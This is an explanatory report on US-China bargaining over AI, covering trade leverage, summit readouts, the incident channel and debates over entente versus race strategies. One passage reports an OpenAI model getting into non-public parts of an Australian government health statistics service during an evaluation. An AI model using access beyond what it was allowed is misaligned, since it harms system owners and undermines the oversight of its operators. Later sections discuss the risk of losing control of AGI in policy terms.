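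The chairs compared these models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. In a foreword on the House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) website, they argued that models would be even harder to remove because people can copy, adapt and rename them. Their 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and building an American alternative, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

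The companies' answers suggest less dependence than the chairs fear. DoorDash said it would need six months to replace one model that is part of a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash have never paid a Chinese developer, so Beijing has no contract to cancel. Three companies are too few to show how dependent American business is as a whole.

Beijing could still restrict future models. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the most advanced ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Kotasthane and colleagues expect restrictions from about late 2028, once foreign users depend on Chinese technology. But anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it, and the best American open-weight model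 is only about three months behind the best Chinese one.

Moolenaar and Garbarino would probably welcome such restrictions, since they want Americans to stop using these models anyway. Beijing might get more in return for promising to stop publishing models that are dangerous no matter who uses them, such as those that can break into computers. Chinese legal scholars already favour this for China's own security, so Beijing might find the promise easy to make.

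### What China needs from others

China's trade surplus equals about 6% of its economy, and if foreigners stopped buying, Chinese factories would have to close or find customers at home. But no single country could force that choice. China's exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, yet its total surplus grew by about a fifth because it sold more elsewhere. Washington would have far more leverage if Europe and other large markets acted with it. They have sometimes moved in the same direction, as in 2024, when the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100% and the European Union added duties of up to 35.3%.

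Tariffs like these give Chinese carmakers and battery companies a reason to build factories abroad, so they also need other governments to accept their investment. A host government can refuse, or require the company to hire local workers and share its technology. A Chinese battery factory in Ohio would make the United States less dependent on imported batteries, but the factory would still need Chinese materials and engineers.

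China's greatest technological need is chipmaking machines, and money alone cannot quickly replace the foreign ones.

### Comparing the two sides' leverage

Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, that the trade dispute has moved its focus from tariffs to the two countries' export controls. Those controls work at very different speeds. The judgements in this table are approximate.

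| Leverage | Time before it hurts | Cost to the side using it | How fast it erodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | |
| Rare earths | Weeks | Low | Over about a decade, faster if Beijing uses it |
| Batteries and components | Months | High, through lost exports | Slowly |
| Buying American chips | Hardly hurts Nvidia now | Less computing power for Chinese AI | As Huawei's output grows |
| Open-weight models | Months, and only for new models | Lost influence and customers | Quickly, as rivals publish theirs |
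| **United States and allies** | | | |
| AI chips | Months to years | Lost sales | Over several years |
| Chipmaking machines | Years | Lost sales, many of them Dutch and Japanese | Slowly until at least 2030 |
| Access to markets | Weeks to months | Higher prices for consumers | As China finds other buyers |

China can do more damage than the United States and its allies in a month, but less over ten years. Rare earths are therefore very useful for deterring or reversing a sudden American measure, but less useful for winning a lasting concession, because each cut-off gives other countries a stronger reason to pay for their own refineries. The threat also did not stop Washington from issuing the rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026, a week after Beijing extended its suspension. Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction" but left the suspension in place.

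A direct exchange of chips for rare earths would favour China in one way, because chips last for years while factories need more magnets every month. If the deal collapsed after a year, China would keep its chips and American factories would soon run short of magnets again. The United States could offset this advantage by asking for a large stock of magnets and refined metals in advance. A year's supply would give it time to react, but not to build its own industry.

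## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither has promised to limit its own AI development. The concessions they have exchanged cover tariffs, farm goods, minerals, shipping fees and a few export controls.

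Very little of what the two governments have agreed is in a joint document. After each summit they publish separate accounts, known as readouts, and officials often add to them in interviews. A commitment in both readouts is better established than one that a single official describes on television.

### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules, and held no second round under Biden.

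Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes talks in which the two delegations had different aims. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, with senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. China's foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, supported by the agencies that usually handle technical AI questions. The Americans wanted to discuss specific dangers, including China's misuse of AI. The Chinese officials treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as earlier climate talks had done, and protested against the chip controls.

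The mismatch probably explains why the meeting achieved so little, but it explains the long silence afterward less well, since Beijing could have sent different people the next time. Biden left office eight months after the meeting. The Trump administration was lukewarm about restarting the talks, and the two governments put most of their effort into chips.

Biden and Xi reached one agreement about AI, at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and China's official summary included the same point. It was the first time American and Chinese leaders had said this together.

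The promise required neither country to give up much, because neither was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. Under the statement, AI could still analyse radar data, judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, with a person approving the launch a few minutes later. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two governments to agree on more detailed red lines.

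### The trade truce of autumn 2025

The two countries' most detailed bargain had little to do with AI. In spring 2025 they raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, then cut them. The dispute resumed in October over China's new rare-earth rules, and Trump threatened another 100% tariff. He and Xi settled it on 30 October in Busan, South Korea, on terms that their negotiators had prepared in Kuala Lumpur.

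- The United States halved a 20% tariff that it had imposed over the fentanyl trade, and kept a further set of tariffs suspended for a year. It suspended port fees on Chinese ships. It also suspended a month-old rule that had extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted one.
- China suspended the October rare-earth rules, its own port fees and many of its retaliatory tariffs. It also promised to act against shipments of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and to buy American soybeans. The White House gave the amounts as 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years.

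The two governments described the deal differently. In its first summary, China's commerce ministry confirmed the suspensions but mentioned only an expansion of farm trade and gave no tonnages.

Washington's suspension of the rule on blacklisted companies shows that it will trade away an export control when it needs something badly enough. The suspension changed which companies needed a licence, but not the performance limits on AI chips.

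Nearly a year later, both sides could say fairly precisely how well the truce was working, because purchases of goods such as soybeans are easy to check. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the trade talks, said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm products.

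### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced one by then.

In interviews, Bessent and Trump described the dialogue somewhat differently. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" of best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. He brought up the dialogue just after saying that American models were improving sharply, and his first example was Anthropic's Mythos. Trump was less specific, telling Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other".

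Keeping powerful models from terrorists is the easiest aim for the two governments to share, because neither has to give up anything it wants for itself. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, suggested a wider aim, a "race to the top" on safety, and said the two sides should check the brakes before setting off.

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that officials held the first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade consultations, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Responsibility for AI talks had moved from the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva to trade negotiators.

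### Washington, September 2026

During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet and China's version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), match on the main points.

The American and Chinese texts use different terms for the technology. The American text uses the name "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference mostly reflects Trump's taste in names, but it could cause confusion if the two sides tried to write limits on superintelligence in the ordinary sense.

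The incident channel is the most practical AI measure the two governments have agreed on, though they have not defined its main terms. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but the fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

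A recent case shows why the definition matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during what the company described as an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American cyberattack. A quick warning could have prevented that, but Washington would have had to learn of the incident from a private company, decide that it was serious enough to report, and admit that an American model had broken into a Chinese government system, none of which it is yet obliged to do.

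EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who compares the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He warns that a government could still mistake a technical fault for an attack unless the two countries share criteria for when to send an alert and how to respond to one.

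Within days of the summit, both governments had said that the dialogue should have a limited role. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". When a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI, he replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

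The trade results were more specific. The two sides extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. They also agreed to discuss cutting tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods, set up a working group on agriculture, and arrange Chinese purchases of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). The $30 billion is roughly 7% of what China sold to the United States in 2025. Bessent said he had met Vice Premier He Lifeng, his Chinese counterpart, to see if they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", but they did not reach a bigger deal.

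### Preparing for November

A Chinese official involved in the talks said the September negotiators ran short of time and left the details of the AI dialogue for November. The explanation appears in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary proposes an agenda much more demanding than anything in the September texts. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report one.

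The Chinese government gave less detail. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would take part. The foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking "the competent department", which she did not name, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026).

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to create the alert channel and share methods of testing advanced models before release. He also wanted them to discuss keeping the technology subject to human judgement. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

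Sharing test methods would be useful even without such a commitment. If American and Chinese testers measured dangerous abilities the same way, their governments could at least agree on which models were dangerous, and any later limit would depend on that agreement. But China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, three days after Washington filed its new rule on rented chips, and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Neither side has published the plan, and it isn't clear how much of it will concern AI.

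The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. His wording varied during the interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first referred to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without human involvement.

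These are very different promises. Requiring a person to take part in every military decision would prevent drones from choosing their own targets, but requiring a person only to approve the start of a major operation would let thousands of drones choose their own targets once it has begun. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi agreed to in 2024, since an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it.

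China's readout confirms neither version. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, with no reference to the military. This could include what Bessent described, or it could equally be the general principle that Chinese officials often repeat. In the same report, Trump offers more cooperation on agriculture, energy and "super intelligence", so the two leaders use different words for AI even in Chinese.

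| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use them | The same |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | On the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | On the risks and benefits of AI |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed, with no definition of an incident | Agreed, with no definition of an incident |
| Testing models before release, November 2026 | Bessent expects the two sides to share methods | Not in the public summary |
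| Military AI, November 2026 | Bessent says humans must be involved | AI in general must stay under human control |

### Did the November exchange take place?

It is unclear whether officials held the AI exchange that both governments had promised for November. In September Bessent discussed holding it in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit. Two days before the leaders met there, neither government had announced a separate date. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, in an opinion essay for the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026), still described the next dialogue as due that month.

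Bessent travelled to Shenzhen, where He Lifeng sat in on the leaders' meeting. They may have discussed AI there and counted that as the exchange, but neither government has published a list of participants or any result on the questions left over from September, such as which incidents to report. A conversation between two trade negotiators would be a poor substitute for a meeting of people who test models.

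### Miami and 10 January

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade is the topic most clearly on the agenda. Trump administration officials said before the trip that they would not announce the tariff cuts in Shenzhen, so the leaders will probably have to settle the cuts and the future of the truce in Miami. The new Board of Trade, which is working out the cuts, first met on 13 November, by video.

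AI is less likely to come up at the summit itself, because the United States has asked the Group of 20 not to govern it. The two presidents could still discuss it privately.

Washington and Beijing will have less than four weeks between the summit and the end of the truce on 10 January. If they let it lapse, China could bring its October 2025 rare-earth rules into force, and the United States could restore the measures it suspended. Another short extension would be the easiest option, and the two governments have already chosen it once. It would also keep both sides under deadline pressure, though that pressure weakens with each extension.

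### Why they trade soybeans but not restraint

The planned tariff cuts cover only goods that both governments consider "non-strategic", mostly American farm products and Chinese consumer goods. The two governments have also bargained over strategic goods, especially rare earths, but mainly to undo measures that one of them had just taken. Neither is publicly known to have offered tariff cuts or chips in exchange for limits on AI.

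Trump's explanation is that the two countries are competing, which fits the record well. The incident channel, the nuclear statement and the talks on testing do not slow either side's progress in AI, while a limit on development would. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a government that believes this will see little safety in slowing down.

Distrust is another common explanation, and it is a much bigger obstacle to a deal on AI than to one on soybeans. The two governments agreed the truce in the middle of a tariff war, despite their distrust, because each could see what the other was doing at its ports and customs offices and could retaliate within days. Neither can easily see what the other is training in its data centres. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that distrust could hinder even modest cooperation, and suggested starting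 with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

Some on the Chinese side also fear that Washington would use safety as another way to hold China back. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules for assessing risk that the United States alone had defined. Later events gave her little reason to change her mind. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about it on 16 November, the day Washington filed the rule on rented chips, Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, according to China News Service (2026). Beijing could see even a limit that applied equally to both countries as containment, because it would preserve the American lead.

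The fear may not be a complete explanation, because China has not proposed limits of its own. It has instead asked for a larger role for the United Nations, where an agreement would take years and would probably be weak.

Domestic politics also favours farm goods. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that agriculture is a relatively easy area in which to show results and build trust, and that a farm deal would help Trump after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Soybean farmers notice a Chinese order within a season, which makes it more visible to voters than a company's decision not to train an AI model.

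Bessent and He now handle both AI and tariffs, so unlike the mismatched delegations in Geneva, they could in principle trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. But neither is an expert on AI, and a quarrel over soybeans or chips could now hold up the talks on AI safety. California might offer a way around both governments. Jerry McNerney, a state senator there, told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could build trust with China first while Washington moved slowly. But a state cannot change tariffs or export controls, so it has little to offer in a negotiation.

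## Would China leave frontier AI to others in return for markets?

China probably would not give up frontier AI for market access on any terms that Washington could credibly offer today, because Washington could withdraw that access much faster than China could rebuild its place at the frontier. The exchange would look better to Chinese leaders if they thought they had already lost the race. The best-known American proposals therefore call for the United States to win the race before making the offer.

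### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the entente strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its rivals. This lead would give the coalition military superiority. The coalition would also offer a share of AI's benefits to every country that supported it, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would be better off accepting "the same bargain as the rest of the world", giving up the competition in return for the benefits.

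Amodei filled in the terms in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would trade chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other, defend each other, and harmonise their rules for approving medicines developed with AI. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and coordinate their safety rules. According to Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Amodei wants rules under which independent testers would examine powerful models and governments could block those that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

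The condition on repression would probably be the hardest for Beijing to accept, because the Communist Party uses AI for censorship and surveillance and sees both as necessary to its rule. Leopold Aschenbrenner asked less of China in *Situational Awareness*. Under his proposal, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology.

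Aschenbrenner would make this offer only once it was clear that the United States would win. The timing is partly meant to prevent a desperate attack, since a country falling behind would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before the lead became irreversible. Washington would have to make the offer after China had given up hope of catching up but before it decided to strike, and those moments could be very close together. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises the same problem in response to Amodei, asking how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage he wants.

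The United States does not have such an advantage in models today. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says it could have a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops distillation, and expects such a lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. But a longer lead would also make American promises less believable, because if China were two years behind, it could do little to punish Washington for keeping the benefits to itself.

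The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than it first appears, because China was not among the many countries that accepted civilian nuclear help and did without the bomb. It tested its first bomb in 1964, when it was far poorer than it is now, and later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of the five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

### What the broader economic proposals ask for

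Proposals for a wider settlement between the two countries describe the trade side in much more detail, but they do not ask China to leave the frontier. Wu (2025), in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*, offers the fullest version from the Chinese side. Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, wants negotiators to begin with the economy and use the trust they build there to tackle regional security and international institutions. He proposes these economic exchanges:

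- China buys more American goods, and the United States loosens its export controls and takes civilian companies such as Huawei off its blacklist.
- China encourages its companies to invest in American factories, and the United States removes the obstacles to that investment.
- The United States eases its limits on technology, and China eases its limits on rare earths.

Under Wu's bargain, Washington would press Taiwan not to move towards independence, and Beijing would reduce its military activity around the island. AI appears only as one of four subjects for a strategic dialogue, along with nuclear weapons, space and cyber threats. The bargain would help China develop frontier AI, since it would give Huawei and Chinese AI developers more American technology.

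Einar Tangen (2026), an American commentator writing in a Chinese state magazine after the May 2026 summit, uses "grand bargain" more loosely. *The Emergence of a 'Grand Bargain'* describes a tacit understanding that the two countries will keep competing within limits. It would cover trade, Iran, Ukraine and Taiwan, with no concession on AI.

The main American proposal comes from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. Its *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship* recommends letting Chinese companies build factories in advanced industries such as batteries if they transfer technology and create good jobs. One model is a European Union proposal under which Chinese investments above €100 million would have to meet four of six conditions, including joint ventures, local hiring and technology transfer. Oren Cass, a conservative economic commentator,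 objects that subsidised Chinese companies could drive American ones out of business and then leave. The institute replies that the government can attach conditions and monitor whether companies meet them.

According to China Books Review's *Keep it simple*, China was reportedly considering investments that would create up to half a million American jobs, which would take roughly $275 billion. By Wu's figures, Chinese direct investment in the United States peaked at $45 billion to $50 billion in 2016, so investing that much would take almost six years even at the record pace.

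### A deal written out

No prominent author on either side appears to have explicitly proposed exchanging markets or manufacturing for limits on frontier AI. People who want China to leave the frontier offer it "benefits" but say little about tariffs or factories. Those who do write about tariffs and factories do not ask for AI limits. The following deal combines terms from both groups and fills the gaps with invented ones.

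1. **The limit.** For ten years, no Chinese developer trains or releases a general-purpose model that does better on an agreed set of tests than the best American model on sale 12 months earlier.
2. **Freedom below the limit.** Chinese companies may use weaker models however they like, including in robots and cars, and may sell them abroad or publish their weights.
3. **Access to American models.** American developers sell their public models to Chinese civilian customers on the same terms as to anyone else.
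4. **Tariffs.** Congress passes a law capping tariffs on a list of Chinese civilian goods for ten years.
5. **Investment.** Chinese companies may build battery, car and solar factories in the United States if they hire local workers and license their technology to American partners.
6. **Materials.** China promptly licenses exports of rare earths and magnets to civilian buyers.
7. **Non-interference.** The United States promises not to use its lead in AI to interfere in China's internal affairs.
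8. **Exit.** If either side breaks one clause, the other may suspend all of its own obligations.

Published estimates put Chinese models three to eight months behind American ones, so the limit would push them back by another four to nine months. It would also require tests that both governments trusted and a way to detect models that a company had trained in secret.

American companies, as well as the US government, would have to reverse their policies to give China access to American models. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic official, told the Senate that his company bars customers in China and companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. Beijing might not want access anyway. It turns away approved American chips, as Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) describes, and it has even more reason to be wary of rented models, because a foreign company can switch them off.

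Under the limit, China would also lose some of the markets the deal is meant to provide. Chinese customers pay little for chatbots and other text services, so a growing share of Chinese developers' revenue comes from abroad, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Some foreign customers would leave if Chinese models had to stay a year behind.

### What access would have to be worth

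Beijing would gain from the deal if

b × T > Δp × L

where *b* is the value of the access each year, *T* is the number of years Beijing expects it to last, Δ*p* is how much the deal raises the chance that China falls permanently behind, and *L* is the damage if that happens. Δ*p* measures only the added risk, because China might fall permanently behind without a deal too.

The numbers in this table are invented. A value of 1 means one per cent of China's annual economic output, and the numbers are not adjusted for people's usual preference for money now over money later.

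| Situation | b | T | Gain | Δp | L | Expected loss | Beijing's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington is unreliable | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10% | 100 | 10 | No |
| Washington is reliable | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10% | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| Reliable, but AI is decisive | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | No |
| Unreliable, but China has already lost | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1% | 100 | 1 | Yes |

The four-year average is based on a 25% chance, at the end of each year, that Washington withdraws the access. Cutting that chance to 5% raises the average to 20 years. The value of *b* is generous, because China's exports to the United States were worth about 2% of its economy in 2025. A gain of 1% of the economy would require those exports to grow by about half, and by more once the cost of imported parts is subtracted.

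The last row shows why the entente strategy calls for establishing a lead before making the offer. If Chinese leaders think they will lose anyway, signing adds little risk and a modest offer could be enough. But as long as China remains a few months behind and expects to stay close, Δ*p* is large, which would undermine the strategy.

A deal also requires the two governments to disagree about how much frontier AI matters. If both thought superintelligence would decide the balance of power, Beijing would not give up the frontier for any tariff cut, and if neither did, Washington would have no reason to offer one. The trade works best if American leaders think the frontier is decisive while Chinese leaders care mainly about using AI in factories and services, which is roughly how many analysts describe the two countries' official policies.

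That difference might disappear during the negotiation. A landowner who receives a very high offer for an ordinary field will wonder whether there is oil under it, and a large American offer could make Beijing wonder whether the frontier is worth more than it thought. Something similar happened in September 2026, after Amodei wrote about the dangers of advanced AI and the need to keep chips from China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, responded that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as a technology that will settle national security and the future of civilisation.

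### How quickly each side could back out

In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods above 100% in about a week. After the May 2026 summit, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expected American trade policy to remain "in flux and at the whim of the president". A tariff cap passed by Congress would be harder to undo, but Congress has lately been more eager than the president to restrict technology trade with China.

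China would take longer to recover its position in AI, and how much longer would depend on what it kept and how the technology developed. Under the deal above, it would still have its chips, its researchers and models about a year old. If progress stayed steady, its developers could perhaps return to their present position within a year or so, because following takes fewer resources than leading. But if AI systems were doing most AI research by then, a year's delay could be very hard to make up.

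Beijing would have some protection, because it could answer a new tariff by withholding rare earths. But that threat should weaken by the mid-2030s, so a ten-year deal signed in 2027 could still be in force after the threat had lost much of its strength. The threat would weaken sooner if American companies used the promised licences to build large stocks of magnets.

Each new Chinese factory in the United States would give China more to lose, because Washington could seize it or drive it out in a dispute. But the factories' American workers and suppliers would have a reason to lobby for the deal. China Books Review argues that TikTok's American investors have similarly helped to moderate the dispute over its ownership.

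### Would robots make factories and frontier AI inseparable?

For now, China can manufacture well without the best AI models. A factory that uses AI to inspect parts or schedule deliveries rarely needs a frontier system. A limit that kept a Chinese carmaker's AI models a year behind the frontier would barely affect its business.

This would change if robots learned to do unfamiliar work. A machine that can follow spoken instructions, handle objects it has never seen and recover from mistakes needs a general-purpose model, and the model's quality would affect what a factory could make and at what cost. The 12-month limit would then hold back Chinese manufacturing as well as Chinese chatbots. Negotiators could exempt robot models, but they would struggle to write an exemption that developers could not use to build a frontier model under another name. Beijing would also be unlikely to leave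 robots out of its plans, since AI in robots and other machines is one of its main priorities.

Advanced robots might also make the market access China receives worth little. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to automate physical work and fill the leading country with rapidly multiplying robot factories. If he is right, the United States would need far fewer Chinese goods soon after China had agreed to rely on selling them. Even if the United States kept its promise of low tariffs, Chinese exporters would struggle to sell products that American factories could make more cheaply.

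Bauschard is sceptical of this picture and asks why people treat AI models as decisive while paying less attention to manufacturing, energy, minerals and engineering talent. Robot factories still need land, power, motors and magnets, and China is strong in most of these. A country with the best models but few factories might take many years to build more. China's manufacturing role and the access the deal promises would then keep their value for longer.

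Manufacturing and frontier AI are therefore easiest to separate now, when AI matters least to the balance of power. A ten-year deal would have to last into a period when they may be much harder to separate.

### Does Washington have enough leverage?

The political scientist William Norris, of Texas A&M University, gives three conditions for economic pressure to work. The side applying it must need the trade less than its target does (asymmetry). The target must be unable to find a similar product elsewhere at a similar price (inelasticity). The demand must be small enough for the target to accept (proportionality). Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, concludes in *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a runner-up in an essay contest, that American tariffs and export controls over the past decade met none of these conditions.

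Andrade's evidence is strongest on tariffs. China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept growing because companies bought more from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. He is less persuasive on export controls. China still cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines anywhere, so those controls do meet the test of inelasticity.

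Norris wrote about pressure, but his conditions are also useful for judging an offer of markets:

- **Asymmetry** is weak. The American market matters to China, but ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that Beijing has reduced its dependence on it in recent years, and American factories need Chinese magnets.
- **Inelasticity** is also weak. Chinese exporters found other customers when American tariffs rose in 2025. The offer would be worth much more if Europe, Japan and other large markets joined it.
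- **Proportionality** is the weakest. Beijing has made self-sufficiency in advanced technology a national goal, and the deal would ask it to accept second place by treaty.

Andrade argues that no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential, so more money might not fix the last problem, but a smaller demand might. An article in China Books Review cites the China specialist Bonnie Glaser, who thinks Beijing mainly wants to avoid harm such as the most aggressive tariffs. The article suggests that China would probably settle for a halt to new technology controls and would not insist on a major loosening of the old ones. It also proposes targeted exemptions, such as letting Chinese researchers use American-controlled cloud computing for medical research. This would share a benefit of AI that Washington could later withdraw, but Beijing would make only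 a similarly small concession in return.

### Is the entente itself a race?

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects the entente strategy because he thinks it would cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. He argues that if democracies build AI as fast as they can to gain a lead, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so everyone would lose no matter who built it first.

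Tegmark proposes that each country set its own safety standards for AI, as countries do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that people can control, but they could not build AGI until they showed, with numbers, that it was safe. He thinks the US and Chinese governments would do this out of self-interest, since neither wants its own companies to build something that might overthrow it.

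Supporters of the entente reply that a lead allows time for safety. Aschenbrenner imagined the United States delaying by six months at a critical moment to check its systems. If it had been 24 months ahead, it would still lead by 18 months, but if it had been only three months ahead, it would fall three months behind. Anthropic adds that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate.

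Slowing down may set the United States back less than its politicians fear. Parrack thinks the country has room to slow down because of its advantage in computing power. Scott Alexander estimates in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, that the measures safety advocates are asking for would change the race by perhaps 1% or 2%.

Whether a lead gives the world more time to make AGI safe depends on how a country gets that lead. A leader willing to wait can do so only until its rival builds AGI. Suppose, using invented dates, that without a race the United States would build AGI at the start of 2030 and China six months later, and that racing would bring the American date forward to the start of 2028 and lengthen the lead to 18 months. The lead would triple, but China would build AGI in mid-2029 instead of mid-2030, leaving the world a year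 less to make it safe.

Export controls delay the rival without speeding up the leader, so they are the part of the entente strategy least open to Tegmark's objection, provided they do not provoke China into a much larger effort. A fast leader may also gain something by pausing late in the race, when it can study more advanced systems. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he says he saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

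People also disagree about whether a permanent dictatorship or a loss of control over AI is more likely. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, and someone who thinks this is the more likely disaster will accept more risk to keep China behind. Tegmark answers that even someone who shares this fear should not build a system nobody can control, because the dictatorship and its opponents would both lose power.

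Amodei has since moved partly towards Tegmark's position. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models because AI is now speeding up its own development. He wants democracies to coordinate first and then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He also wants Washington to keep denying China chips and chipmaking machines.

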